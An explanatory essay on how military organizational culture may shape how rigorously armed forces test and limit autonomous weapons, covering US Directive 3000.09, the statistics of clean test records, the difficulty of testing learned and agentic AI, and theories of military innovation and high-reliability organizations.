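# How military organizational culture predicts willingness to test and constrain autonomous systems

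## What does it mean to test and constrain an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without further human input. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets this way. Such weapons are not new. Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the usual definition includes landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar. None of these needs artificial intelligence, but newer weapons often do. Engineers train the software that recognizes targets on examples instead of writing out its rules, and nobody can tell from inspecting the finished program how it will behave in a new place.

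How much proof a weapon needs before soldiers use it depends partly on which service (a branch of the armed forces, such as an army, navy or air force) will own it. Services differ in their tasks, equipment and organizational culture, meaning the shared beliefs and norms about what the organization is for and how its work should be done. For example, an officer who halts a trial over an odd reading may be respected in one unit and seen as obstructive in another. How well such cultural differences predict the treatment of autonomous weapons is an open question, and answering it requires a clear definition of what it means to test and constrain them.

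Adoption, testing and operating limits are separate outcomes that are easy to confuse. Adoption is bringing a new weapon into regular use, with the units, training and doctrine it needs. Testing is finding out what the weapon does. Operating limits are restrictions on where, when, against what and under whose authority it may act. A service that likes a weapon may buy thousands after a few demonstrations, so the number purchased is a poor measure of testing. A service that dislikes a weapon may demand repeated trials to delay it, which is called obstructive testing, so the number of tests is weak evidence of motive. Another service may skip most of the tests and, because it knows the weapon is largely untested, let it fire only when an operator approves each shot.

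Definitions affect all three, because the rules don't apply to a weapon that falls outside the definition. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood think a political aim shaped that wording. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A United Nations expert group has since settled on a definition that is close to the American one but covers only systems that can attack "in a way that results in loss of life".

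### The steps of testing

Engineers and officials use testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to find out whether a system meets its specification (verification) and does what its users need (validation). A seeker that finds tanks in open fields, as its specification requires, passes verification but may still be useless to an army that fights in towns.

Testing and constraining an autonomous weapon starts with a written specification of what it must do, in which conditions, and what it must never do. For example, it might have to recognize an armored vehicle at two kilometers in rain, and break off if it loses its position fix. If the specification is vague, no test result can contradict it, so the weapon cannot fail.

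Next, in developmental testing, the developer or someone working for it runs the system in simulation, in the laboratory and on a range to find faults and check that it meets its specification. Faults found at this stage are fairly cheap to repair. Operational testing then checks whether the weapon would work in combat by having typical users operate it under realistic conditions, with tired crews, bad weather and an opponent who jams signals and sets out decoys. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office independent of the services, oversees this stage.

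A legal weapons review determines whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that joined the protocol to make this determination. The United States has not joined but conducts reviews under its own policy. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it can be directed at a specific military target. They can assess a rifle mostly from its design, but whether an autonomous weapon meets the targeting requirement depends on how reliably its software distinguishes military targets from civilian ones. Only test data can establish that reliability, so limited testing weakens the legal review.

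Approval to field a weapon comes after testing and evaluation. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which applies judgment to the data. Whoever decides on fielding then weighs that judgment against operational need, cost and schedule. This person usually sits outside the test organization and may field a weapon with known faults. In a war this can be the right choice, provided that somebody knowingly accepted the risk.

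Monitoring begins after a weapon is fielded. Units record failures and near misses, engineers retest the weapon after changes, and commanders tighten or relax its operating limits. In practice the steps overlap. Lawyers ideally review a design before anyone builds it, and a weapon that does badly in operational testing goes back to its developers.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and reissued on January 25, 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Its purpose from the start was to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists summarized at the time, listed human error, coding errors, degraded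 communications and enemy cyberattack among the possible causes.

The directive sets requirements for autonomous weapons but prohibits no particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. It also does not require a human to approve every shot. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves considerable discretion to whoever decides what is appropriate. The weapon must go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests, including tests against an adversary who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Changes after the initial operational test require new testing.

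Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

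The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons went through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without a public count of approvals, refusals and waivers, outsiders can read the official policy in the directive but have little evidence of how the Pentagon applies it.

The directive's text may also be about to change, or may have changed already. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, observed that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. One stated aim of the memorandum was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which the Office of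 Senator Ruben Gallego quoted when it announced his letter of protest. Gallego warned against a revision that shortened testing or weakened safeguards. The update was still pending on July 24, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. A draft by Lundgren and Wood dated November 3 still took the American definition from the 2023 text. Congress may also write its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described Senate and House drafts whose passage was uncertain.

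### Why learned software is harder to test than a missile

Physics governs most of what a conventional missile does, so engineers know which quantities matter, such as range, speed, altitude and angle of approach. They can test at the permitted limits of each and infer, with some confidence, what happens in between. Software testers similarly sort inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behavior, then try a few from each class and a few at the borders.

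The inputs to learned software don't divide into convenient classes for testing. A program that recognizes vehicles in camera images responds to patterns in the pixels, and its designers may not know which patterns. Snow on a roof or an unfamiliar paint scheme can change the result. Just six factors (terrain, weather, light, distance, type of target and type of camouflage) with five settings each produce 15,625 combinations, not counting other enemy attempts to fool the software. A program that succeeds in two neighboring combinations may still fail in one that lies between them.

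Behavior also shifts over time. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, list the ways AI differs from ordinary software for a military buyer. Performance can drift as missions and surroundings move away from the training data. Outputs can vary with conditions in ways that rule out exhaustive testing. The underlying models and tools also change quickly, so each new version needs a new baseline.

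Lugo and Davis then traced two hypothetical programs, one AI and one conventional, through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The pathway's core guidance covered cybersecurity and modular design well for both programs. It was weak or absent on how to govern training data, when to retrain and how to handle drift. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but a program office has to find them and decide how to apply them. Because the programs were hypothetical, the exercise can reveal gaps in the guidance but not whether they affected any real program. Still, where guidance is missing, program offices follow local habit, which is where culture would have its effect.

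### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon goes through a series of trials without a single failure. How safe is it? Assume that it fails with the same unknown probability p each time and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

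p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Thirty trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below about 1% takes 300 such trials, and showing that it is below about 0.1% takes 3,000. A weapon with a true failure rate of 5% has a 21% chance of getting through thirty trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

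Whether a failure rate of up to 1% is good enough depends on what counts as a failure. It would be excellent for missed shots, but if the failure is an attack on an ambulance and an army plans to use the weapon ten thousand times, it would allow up to a hundred such attacks.

The bound holds only if its assumptions do, and one of them, that the trials are independent, is easy to violate. If testers run five trials at each of six sites, and the weapon either works at a site or doesn't, the results are closer to six independent trials than thirty. The bound then rises from about 10% to about 39%.

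Changed conditions weaken the guarantee from testing even more. Three hundred trials without a failure in a desert put no upper limit on the failure rate in a snowbound town. If nine tenths of the weapon's missions resemble the tests and one tenth do not, the untested tenth could in principle fail every time, so the upper limit on the failure rate across all missions rises from 1% to about 11%. Engineers may have good reasons from outside the test to expect a lower failure rate.

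A software update also puts earlier trial results in doubt, because the trials tested a program that the unit no longer runs. Engineers can still use those results if they can show that the update did not change the relevant behavior. They often can for conventional code with separate modules, but it is much harder for a retrained model, because retraining may change its response to any input. Repeating 300 trials for each monthly release would mean 3,600 a year. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the bound then applies to the simulator, and someone must still check the simulator against the real world.

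### Systems that change without an update

Agentic AI strains these assumptions further. It is software, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It chooses sources, uses tools, keeps a memory and hands parts of the job to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues asked whether existing methods could provide such testing in command and control, which is how commanders direct their forces. They screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, extracted 240 test practices, and held a dozen interviews in July and August 2026. From the practices they identified eight assumptions that testers make, and they concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight.

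| What test methods assume | What an agentic system does |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behavior into classes and sample them | Tasks that look alike can lead to very different chains of action |
| Testers know the kinds of input in advance | The system picks its own sources while it runs |
| Connected tools and databases stay the same | New tools and agents can join after certification |
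| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early variation spreads |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behavior while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The system reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts behave together as they did alone | Some behavior appears only in the assembled system |
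| A human can understand the system and step in | Opacity and delegation cut the time for stepping in |

The fourth and fifth rows list the conditions behind the 3/n rule. The fifth causes more difficulty in practice because retesting normally starts when someone announces a new version. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of nearby ships for successive watch officers. It passes on its inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. Its behavior drifts from what testers saw, but the configuration records show no change, so nobody orders a new test.

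Another of their scenarios concerns the first row. A system proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would put both under "reassignment", sample one and possibly never look at the other.

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses by comparing written methods with the properties of agentic systems, not by running experiments. They also found their interviewees through personal contacts, and classified programs may have better methods. Still, their reasoning is sound enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who applies an old method to an agentic system, who now has to explain why the method's assumptions hold. Richard and colleagues don't think testing is hopeless, but they argue for narrower claims, such as good performance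 within a defined set of missions, and for test evidence that expires. Officials would then have to keep renewing their approval to field a system.

Much of this software makes recommendations rather than firing weapons, so a directive about weapons may not cover it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, and quotes an analyst calling this a "big change".

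### Five signs of willingness to test

Almost every armed force says that it tests rigorously, so statements are weak evidence. Five things are easier to observe and harder to fake.

Testing first requires money, along with people, ranges, targets and time. As a rough check using the arithmetic above, a program that promises a failure rate below 1% but has paid for only thirty trials cannot have shown that it meets that rate. The schedule matters as much as the budget, because a test that ends a week before delivery leaves no time to fix the problems it finds. High spending can also accompany obstructive testing, so it needs to be considered together with what the service does after the weapon passes.

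A test's realism depends on who operates the weapon and under what conditions. A rehearsed scenario run by contractors' engineers on a clear day is only a demonstration. Tests provide evidence when ordinary crews operate the weapon amid jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, in conditions that resemble the places where the service will fight.

The testers should be independent of the people whose careers depend on the weapon. An observer can judge this by whether the program manager writes the testers' performance reviews, whether the testers hold the raw data or must request it from the manufacturer, and whether they may publish a bad result.

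Another part of constraining a weapon is the power to stop its fielding. Many rules grant this power on paper, but better evidence is a case in which a poor test result delayed a weapon, sent it back for more work or ended it, especially if the service wanted the weapon.

Last, limits should still apply in the field. If tests show that a weapon confuses trucks with buses at dusk, crew training or the software has to include a limit on dusk attacks, and commanders have to keep that limit even when it means passing up targets. Limits that rely on human approval need particular attention because of automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Records of how often operators reject recommendations, and how long they take to decide, give some idea of whether they evaluate each one before approving it.

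## Why do armed forces adopt some new weapons and resist others?

Large organizations develop routines to coordinate thousands of people, and those routines become hard to drop. Armed forces have more reason than most to keep theirs, since a failed experiment may lose them a war. Yet they do change. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, counted five changes between 1945 and 2001 in the US Army's doctrine, its official account of how it plans to fight. Only one came during a war.

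By the political scientist James Q. Wilson's reasoning, people resist changes to their tasks more than changes to their tools. He noted that armies readily replaced horse-drawn carts with trucks, which did the same job. But in the 1930s, American officers who wanted a separate tank corps met resistance from the infantry, which saw tanks as a way to clear obstacles in front of its own soldiers. An autonomous supply truck would leave most officers' tasks unchanged, while an autonomous weapon takes over a decision that many of them spent a career learning to make.

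Scholars disagree about what overcomes this resistance. Their theories concern adoption and doctrine, so readers have to infer the implications for testing from the proposed mechanisms.

### Civilian pressure and foreign threats

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the book that did most to found the field, Posen argues that military organizations dislike uncertainty and rarely change on their own. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders become interested in military plans and force a change. They usually need help from a maverick, an officer with unconventional ideas and the expertise civilians lack.

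Posen's evidence came from Europe between the world wars. Germany developed its fast armored attack and Britain its air defense system after the threat grew and civilians intervened. French politicians left their army to itself, and it settled on the defensive methods associated with the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. Posen found a theory about the balance of power between states somewhat more useful than one about organizations.

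The American record fits Posen's theory less well. As Gallo points out, most of the US Army's changes of doctrine came without civilian compulsion, and in the clearest case of compulsion, when President Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for counterinsurgency, it changed little in practice. Officers may also change doctrine early to keep civilians from intervening. If so, some changes made without visible intervention are consistent with the theory, which makes it harder to refute.

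If Posen is right, the level of threat and the wishes of civilian leaders should explain most of the differences in testing, and a service's culture should explain little. It is less clear whether these factors lead to more testing or less. Leaders who fear a war want weapons soon and have little patience for trials. But civilians can force trials on a reluctant service, and an independent test office such as DOT&E gives them a permanent way to do so. Michael Meese, whose work Gallo cites, thinks civilians are better at stopping military innovations than at starting them. If so, they should find it easier to impose operating limits on a weapon than to make a service want it.

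### Senior officers and promotions

*Winning the Next War* (Rosen, 1994) examines twenty-one innovations, mostly American, and looks for their cause inside the services. In Rosen's account, peacetime innovation begins when a respected senior officer concludes that the next war will differ from the last and works out a new "theory of victory", an account of what that war will look like and how to win it. The argument alone achieves little, because young officers who take up the new way of fighting may ruin their careers while the old branches control promotion. The senior officer therefore creates a new route to high rank, and the change takes hold as officers who followed it reach the top.

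Peacetime change in armed forces is slow. Two of Rosen's three peacetime cases, the US Navy's shift to aircraft carriers and the Marine Corps's shift to amphibious assault, took more than twenty years. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) concludes from an earlier Rosen essay that services take a generation to change, however fast technology moves. A program updated monthly would go through 240 versions in twenty years, so the first specialists in it to become generals would have trained on software that no longer resembled what they commanded.

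A theory of victory also determines what testers look for. If senior officers expect to win with thousands of cheap drones, trials will probably count targets hit but may not measure how often a drone attacks the wrong vehicle after losing contact with its crew. Reviewers of Rosen's book highlighted his finding that intelligence about likely enemies had little influence on innovation. The simulated opponent in a peacetime trial may therefore reflect the sponsor's idea of the next war more than any real army.

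When a new weapon has its own promotion path, some officers learn it well enough to test it properly, but they also have a career reason to hope it passes. While the new specialty is still insecure, skeptics in older branches demand evidence. Once it is established, fewer people have both the knowledge and the motive to question the weapon. Testing is therefore likely to be most rigorous early in a weapon's life and to ease after its supporters take charge. Machine-learning software needs roughly the opposite, because its behavior can keep changing.

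War speeds up the adoption of new weapons because casualties open senior posts to younger officers and units find out quickly whether a weapon works. But units learn only about the war they are fighting. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, observed that the United States spent the years after 2001 fighting insurgents while it bought weapons for a war against a major power. Weapons that succeeded against an enemy without jammers or air defenses gained a combat record, but that record gave little evidence of how they would perform against a major power.

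### Rivals for money and missions

Rosen's theory is about rivalry between branches of a service, such as infantry and armor, but services also compete with each other. Harvey Sapolsky argues that a service accepts painful change when losing money or standing to a rival would be worse. The US Army's behavior in the 1950s fits this argument well. President Eisenhower's defense policy favored nuclear weapons and therefore the Air Force. Fearing for its share of the budget, the Army adopted small nuclear weapons and reorganized its divisions for an atomic battlefield. Gallo reports that the Army returned to conventional doctrine after Kennedy changed the policy.

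Rosen's book has little on rivalry between the services. Gallo criticizes its chapter on the Army's helicopter units for leaving out the other services. The Air Force preferred long-range bombers and had left helicopters to others, and the Marines carried out the first helicopter-borne operation, in Korea in 1951. But rivalry is always present and large changes are rare, so rivalry alone cannot explain when those changes happen. Owen Cote, who studied the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, treats rivalry partly as a link between an outside shock and the service's response.

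A service competing for a mission has an incentive to show its weapon early and keep quiet about its faults, while its rivals have an incentive to find them. Sapolsky thinks nothing improves candor in defense planning like "a very tight budget and a few smart rivals". This is plausible for testing as long as the rivals can see the data. When each service holds its own test results, rivals can criticize only what they know of the weapon from outside, and their criticism may be self-serving. Rivalry can also push a service to pursue weapons that nobody can test realistically. For example, no field exercise could have shown how the Army's new divisions would hold up in a nuclear war.

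### What adoption costs

Armed forces sometimes want a weapon but lack the means to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that adoption takes both money to buy or build the technology and the organizational capacity to change recruiting, training or operations around it. By this account, rich, established forces have the advantage when a weapon is expensive but fits into existing units, while newcomers have it when a weapon is cheap but requires a new way of operating, because they have fewer habits to unlearn. Horowitz also applied the idea to suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a lot of organizational capacity.

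Organizational capacity is harder to measure than money. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli disputed Horowitz's account of suicide bombing. They disagreed with him partly over whether an organization's size is a fair way to test the theory, and Horowitz thought it was not. A theory is hard to disprove when its main variable has no agreed measure, and cultural theories have the same problem.

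The same two resources limit testing, which takes money and soldiers who can be spared from other duties. A force may skip trials its officers would have welcomed because it is poor, while a rich force may run many with little curiosity about the results. Comparisons of culture are therefore fair only between forces that had the money and personnel to run the same tests. Horowitz's theory also suggests that small autonomous drones may escape scrutiny when they fit into existing units. They require no new branch and threaten nobody's job, so forces may adopt them without the arguments that would have led someone to ask for proof.

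### What officers can imagine

The French army of the 1930s, one of Posen's main cases, is also the main case for a cultural theory that contradicts his. In *Imagining War*, Kier argues that French civilians did constrain the army, through a law that shortened conscripts' service. French officers then chose a defensive doctrine, which the law did not require, because they believed that soldiers with so little training could not carry out complicated attacks. In Kier's view, this belief was part of the army's culture, and an army with different beliefs could have responded to the same law with an offensive doctrine.

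In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch blamed the defeat on poor execution rather than doctrine. He also argued, more relevantly here, that French officers may have been right to doubt short-service conscripts. Such conscripts do have less training, so the officers' doubt may have been a sound judgment and not a cultural prejudice. To tell which it was, a researcher would need to find an army with equally short service but different beliefs, and see whether it chose to attack and how well it did.

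Kier's mechanism applies fairly directly to autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires every American service to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment." One service may take this to mean that a person approves each shot, while another may take it to mean that a commander chooses the area and time of an attack. Culture also affects testing, because testers look for the failures they can imagine. Officers who think of war as a contest between machines may check whether the weapon hits the right machine and give less thought to nearby civilians.

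Carl Builder, an analyst at the research organization RAND, argued in *The Masks of War* (1989) that each American military service has an "institutional personality" that outlasts its leaders and its wars. In his account, the Air Force identifies with aircraft and advanced technology, the Navy with tradition and independent command at sea, and the Army with service to the nation and the skill of its soldiers, which it historically valued above new equipment. Austin Long, who later studied the American and British armies, traces such differences to the lessons of formative early wars, which officers' schools pass on.

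Builder's portraits lead naturally to the idea of identity fit, meaning how well a weapon suits a service's preferred way of fighting and the careers of its dominant group. An air force dominated by fighter pilots should accept a drone that flies beside a piloted jet more readily than one that replaces the jet. The effect on testing is less certain. The service might approve the drone it prefers after little testing and hold up the other with excessive trials. Or it might test the preferred drone more rigorously, because it plans to depend on it, and underfund the other, including its testing. Builder's portraits alone do not show which is more likely.

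### Change from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom reviewed this literature and sorted it into four schools: civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, found that the schools conflict less than one might expect. Scholars of culture generally accept that threats and technology start a change, and they use culture to explain its form. Gallo likewise places culture between the outside shock and the military's response. If that is right, culture may have little effect on whether a military buys autonomous weapons but still affect how it tests them.

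Grissom also noticed that all four schools explain change as coming from the top down. They don't account for cases like the German 88-millimeter anti-aircraft gun. German crews in the Spanish Civil War fired it at tanks and discovered that it worked. An army review in 1937 dismissed its use against tanks, but it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan produced many studies of such changes, and some had discouraging results. Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan, as Griffin describes it, suggests that local solutions can reduce the pressure on the whole institution to learn. Nina Kollars found that American soldiers who built their own armed trucks formed networks that solved the immediate problem without necessarily changing the army permanently.

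Writers still disagree about how much armed forces should rely on change from below. Greco, in *Tactical Innovation in the Military*, says the small, cheap improvements made by units are critical to winning battles. Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) argues that lasting change needs senior leaders. Its main example is Ukraine, where drone battalions run their own workshops and adapt quickly, but the army has struggled to turn their discoveries into common doctrine.

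The Ukrainian evidence is compatible with both positions. The workshops help testing because they get feedback from combat within days. But when a workshop retrains a drone's target recognition, the drone's earlier trial results may no longer apply. Crews notice when a drone misses a tank, but they are much less likely to learn that it hit a civilian car several kilometers away, and they have no procedure for counting such errors if they do. Informal testing is therefore likely to improve drones' effectiveness faster than it reduces mistaken strikes on civilians.

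### What the research leaves out

These theories explain why a weapon enters service. The scholars who developed them looked for new doctrine, new units and new careers, and seldom recorded how many trials a weapon went through, who ran them or whether a bad result could have stopped its adoption. A few scholars come closer to these questions, among them Jeffrey Legro on restraint in the Second World War and Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald on attitudes to drones.

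The way researchers define "innovation" adds a bias. Grissom found that scholars of military innovation in practice counted a change as innovation only if it made forces more effective, although in ordinary English a change for the worse can be an innovation too. Suppose that two services each consider ten new weapons, of which three are sound. The first fields all ten without tests, and seven fail in use. The second tests all ten, cancels seven and fields three. A history of successful innovations would record three from each service and would not show that testing had prevented seven failures in the second.

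In RAND's *Predicting Military Innovation*, Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) built indicators for forecasting innovation from the Israeli army, the North Vietnamese army and the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay. They acknowledged that all three were successes and that the framework needed more cases. Without failures for comparison, nobody can tell whether an indicator, such as a senior officer championing a new idea, leads to success or is equally common before failure.

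The main approaches also neglect technology. In a doctoral dissertation, Sickler argues that they either play it down or separate it from the social process of innovation. That may be adequate for a rifle, which changes little after an army adopts it. Adopting learned software, however, leads to further decisions about updates, retraining and retesting, and a theory that stops at adoption misses them.

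### The charge of circularity

Critics of cultural explanations say that culture is vague and that scholars infer it from the behavior it is supposed to explain. For example, an observer might see an air force buy new aircraft quickly, conclude that it loves technology, and then use that love to explain the purchases. Such an explanation fits whatever the air force does, so it can't predict what the air force will do next. Isaacson and colleagues considered the track record of cultural analysis so weak that they chose not to derive any hypotheses from it.

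Gallo, who thinks that culture shapes new doctrine but is not its source, found circular reasoning in standard accounts of the US Army. These accounts list a preference for large wars among the Army's cultural traits. A scholar who then finds manuals about large wars and concludes that culture produced them is treating the same preference as both cause and effect. Gallo instead looked for beliefs behind the preference, such as a fear of being unprepared and the conviction that an army ready for a big war can handle a small one. This explanation is also circular unless there is separate evidence that officers held those beliefs.

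A better reply is to measure culture first, and from separate material. Kier drew on an army's history, its officers' correspondence, the curricula of its schools and its professional journals. For autonomous weapons, a researcher could use each service's doctrine, training and promotion records from before a given weapon appeared. Doctrine indicates what the service thinks wins wars. Training schedules show how many hours crews spend on malfunctions and on reasons to hold fire, and promotion lists show which specialties reach the top ranks and what became of officers who reported bad test results. The researcher would write down a prediction before opening the weapon's test records. It would help if the people who coded the culture did not know the test results.

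This answers the charge of circularity, because the prediction can now turn out wrong. It works better for testing than it did for Gallo's subject, because a study of test records can use doctrine as evidence of culture, while a study of doctrine cannot. However, manuals describe the service as its leaders would like it to be, and the franker letters and memoranda usually stay closed for decades. Culture also changes, though slowly. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Culture Does Matter* (1999) credits the German victory over France in 1940 largely to cultural changes that the German army made in the early 1920s, so a measurement taken too early or too late would have described a different culture.

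Researchers also have few services to compare. A study of forty weapons in four services would have closer to four cases than forty for testing the effect of culture, because weapons in the same service share its culture, its budget and often its commanders.

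## Which features of military culture should lead to rigorous testing?

Research on dangerous technology is more relevant to testing than research on military innovation. Sociologists and engineers have studied for decades why some organizations run reactors, aircraft and nuclear weapons with few disasters while others overlook plain warnings. Their findings suggest six features of a military service's culture that should affect how rigorously it tests autonomous weapons. These six are hypotheses, because the studies concern accidents and daily operations, and none of those described here measured a service's culture and then examined its tests of autonomous weapons.

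### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The theory rests on two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly alters others. When a system has both properties, small faults combine and spread before anyone can respond. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because he thought such systems would have them sooner or later, however good their operators.

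Extra safety devices may not help, since each is one more part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system that is both complex and tightly linked if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because designers can simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts.

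A group of drones that pass targets to one another could easily have both properties. One drone might mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and the others might accept the label and attack within seconds. Trials of single drones would not reveal this problem. A second program that checks the drones' identifications would add little protection if engineers trained it on the same images as the first. By Perrow's reasoning, even a careful service cannot eliminate all such accidents through testing. It can loosen the coupling with operating limits, such as a cap on how many drones may act on one identification.

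### Aircraft carriers and submarines

A high-reliability organization runs hazardous technology with very few accidents, which researchers credit to its habits and norms. The best-known example is the US Navy aircraft carrier, which Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed on board for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). The crews were young, almost all left within about forty months, and they handled jets on a crowded deck among fuel and live weapons. Yet accidents were rarer than Perrow's theory would suggest.

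Rochlin and colleagues found part of the explanation in how crews treated mistakes. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior, and faced no penalty for a false alarm. Crews also checked one another's work. For each landing, separate teams set the four engines controlling the cables that stop the aircraft, while up to a dozen people listened for a wrong number. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a setting error. But the Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody could calculate how often the first check failed.

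The same Navy found it harder to stop a deployment than a landing. To save money, it cut one carrier's pre-deployment training by two weeks. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, the referees adjusted their evaluation to compensate, and the risks to people and equipment visibly rose. Rochlin and colleagues described a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready. Delaying a new weapon resembles delaying a deployment, so the freedom to stop a landing is weaker evidence about testing than it first appears.

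The Navy's submarine programs are a closer match because they require proof before use. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared them with NASA after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Foam had struck shuttles during launch for 22 years, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance issue. The board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, although NASA officials had told it that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble.

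At Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy organization responsible for ships' nuclear propulsion, the director served at least eight years, long enough to live with the results of early decisions. Staff recorded the reasons for every technical requirement. Leaders asked for minority opinions, and if nobody disagreed, management had to supply the criticism itself.

SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding, began two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy limited each submarine's depth and maneuvers until it passed a new certification, so the operating limits depended on evidence. To relax a requirement, program managers needed approval from both the office that owned the requirement and a separate office that verified compliance.

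By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the 3/n rule applies, the upper bound on the accident rate is about one per 1,800 reactor-years. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem. However, the board chose these programs because they had succeeded, and less successful organizations may have had similar rules.

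### Would the same habits work for AI?

Dulac and colleagues doubt that the carrier studies refute Perrow. The carrier researchers watched crews in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather with few consequences. The crews also understood their equipment almost completely. Nobody understands a learned target-recognition program that well, and in war a commander may not be able to wait.

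Carrier crews learned much of their work by trial and error at sea, and they had to relearn parts of it after a major refit. Operators may likewise have to relearn parts of their work when a model is retrained. If high-reliability researchers are right, errors should be most common just after an update, and units that take time to practice with the new version should make fewer of them. A unit that receives a new model every month might not have time to learn each one fully.

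Only some of SUBSAFE's methods transfer to autonomous systems. Its engineers check whether a component meets a fixed requirement and don't estimate its probability of failure, which works for a pipe that must hold a known pressure. But target-recognition software will make some errors in almost any realistic environment, so somebody must decide how many are acceptable and run enough trials to measure them. SUBSAFE's separation of powers is easier to copy, because an independent office can be responsible for an error limit as well as a pressure limit.

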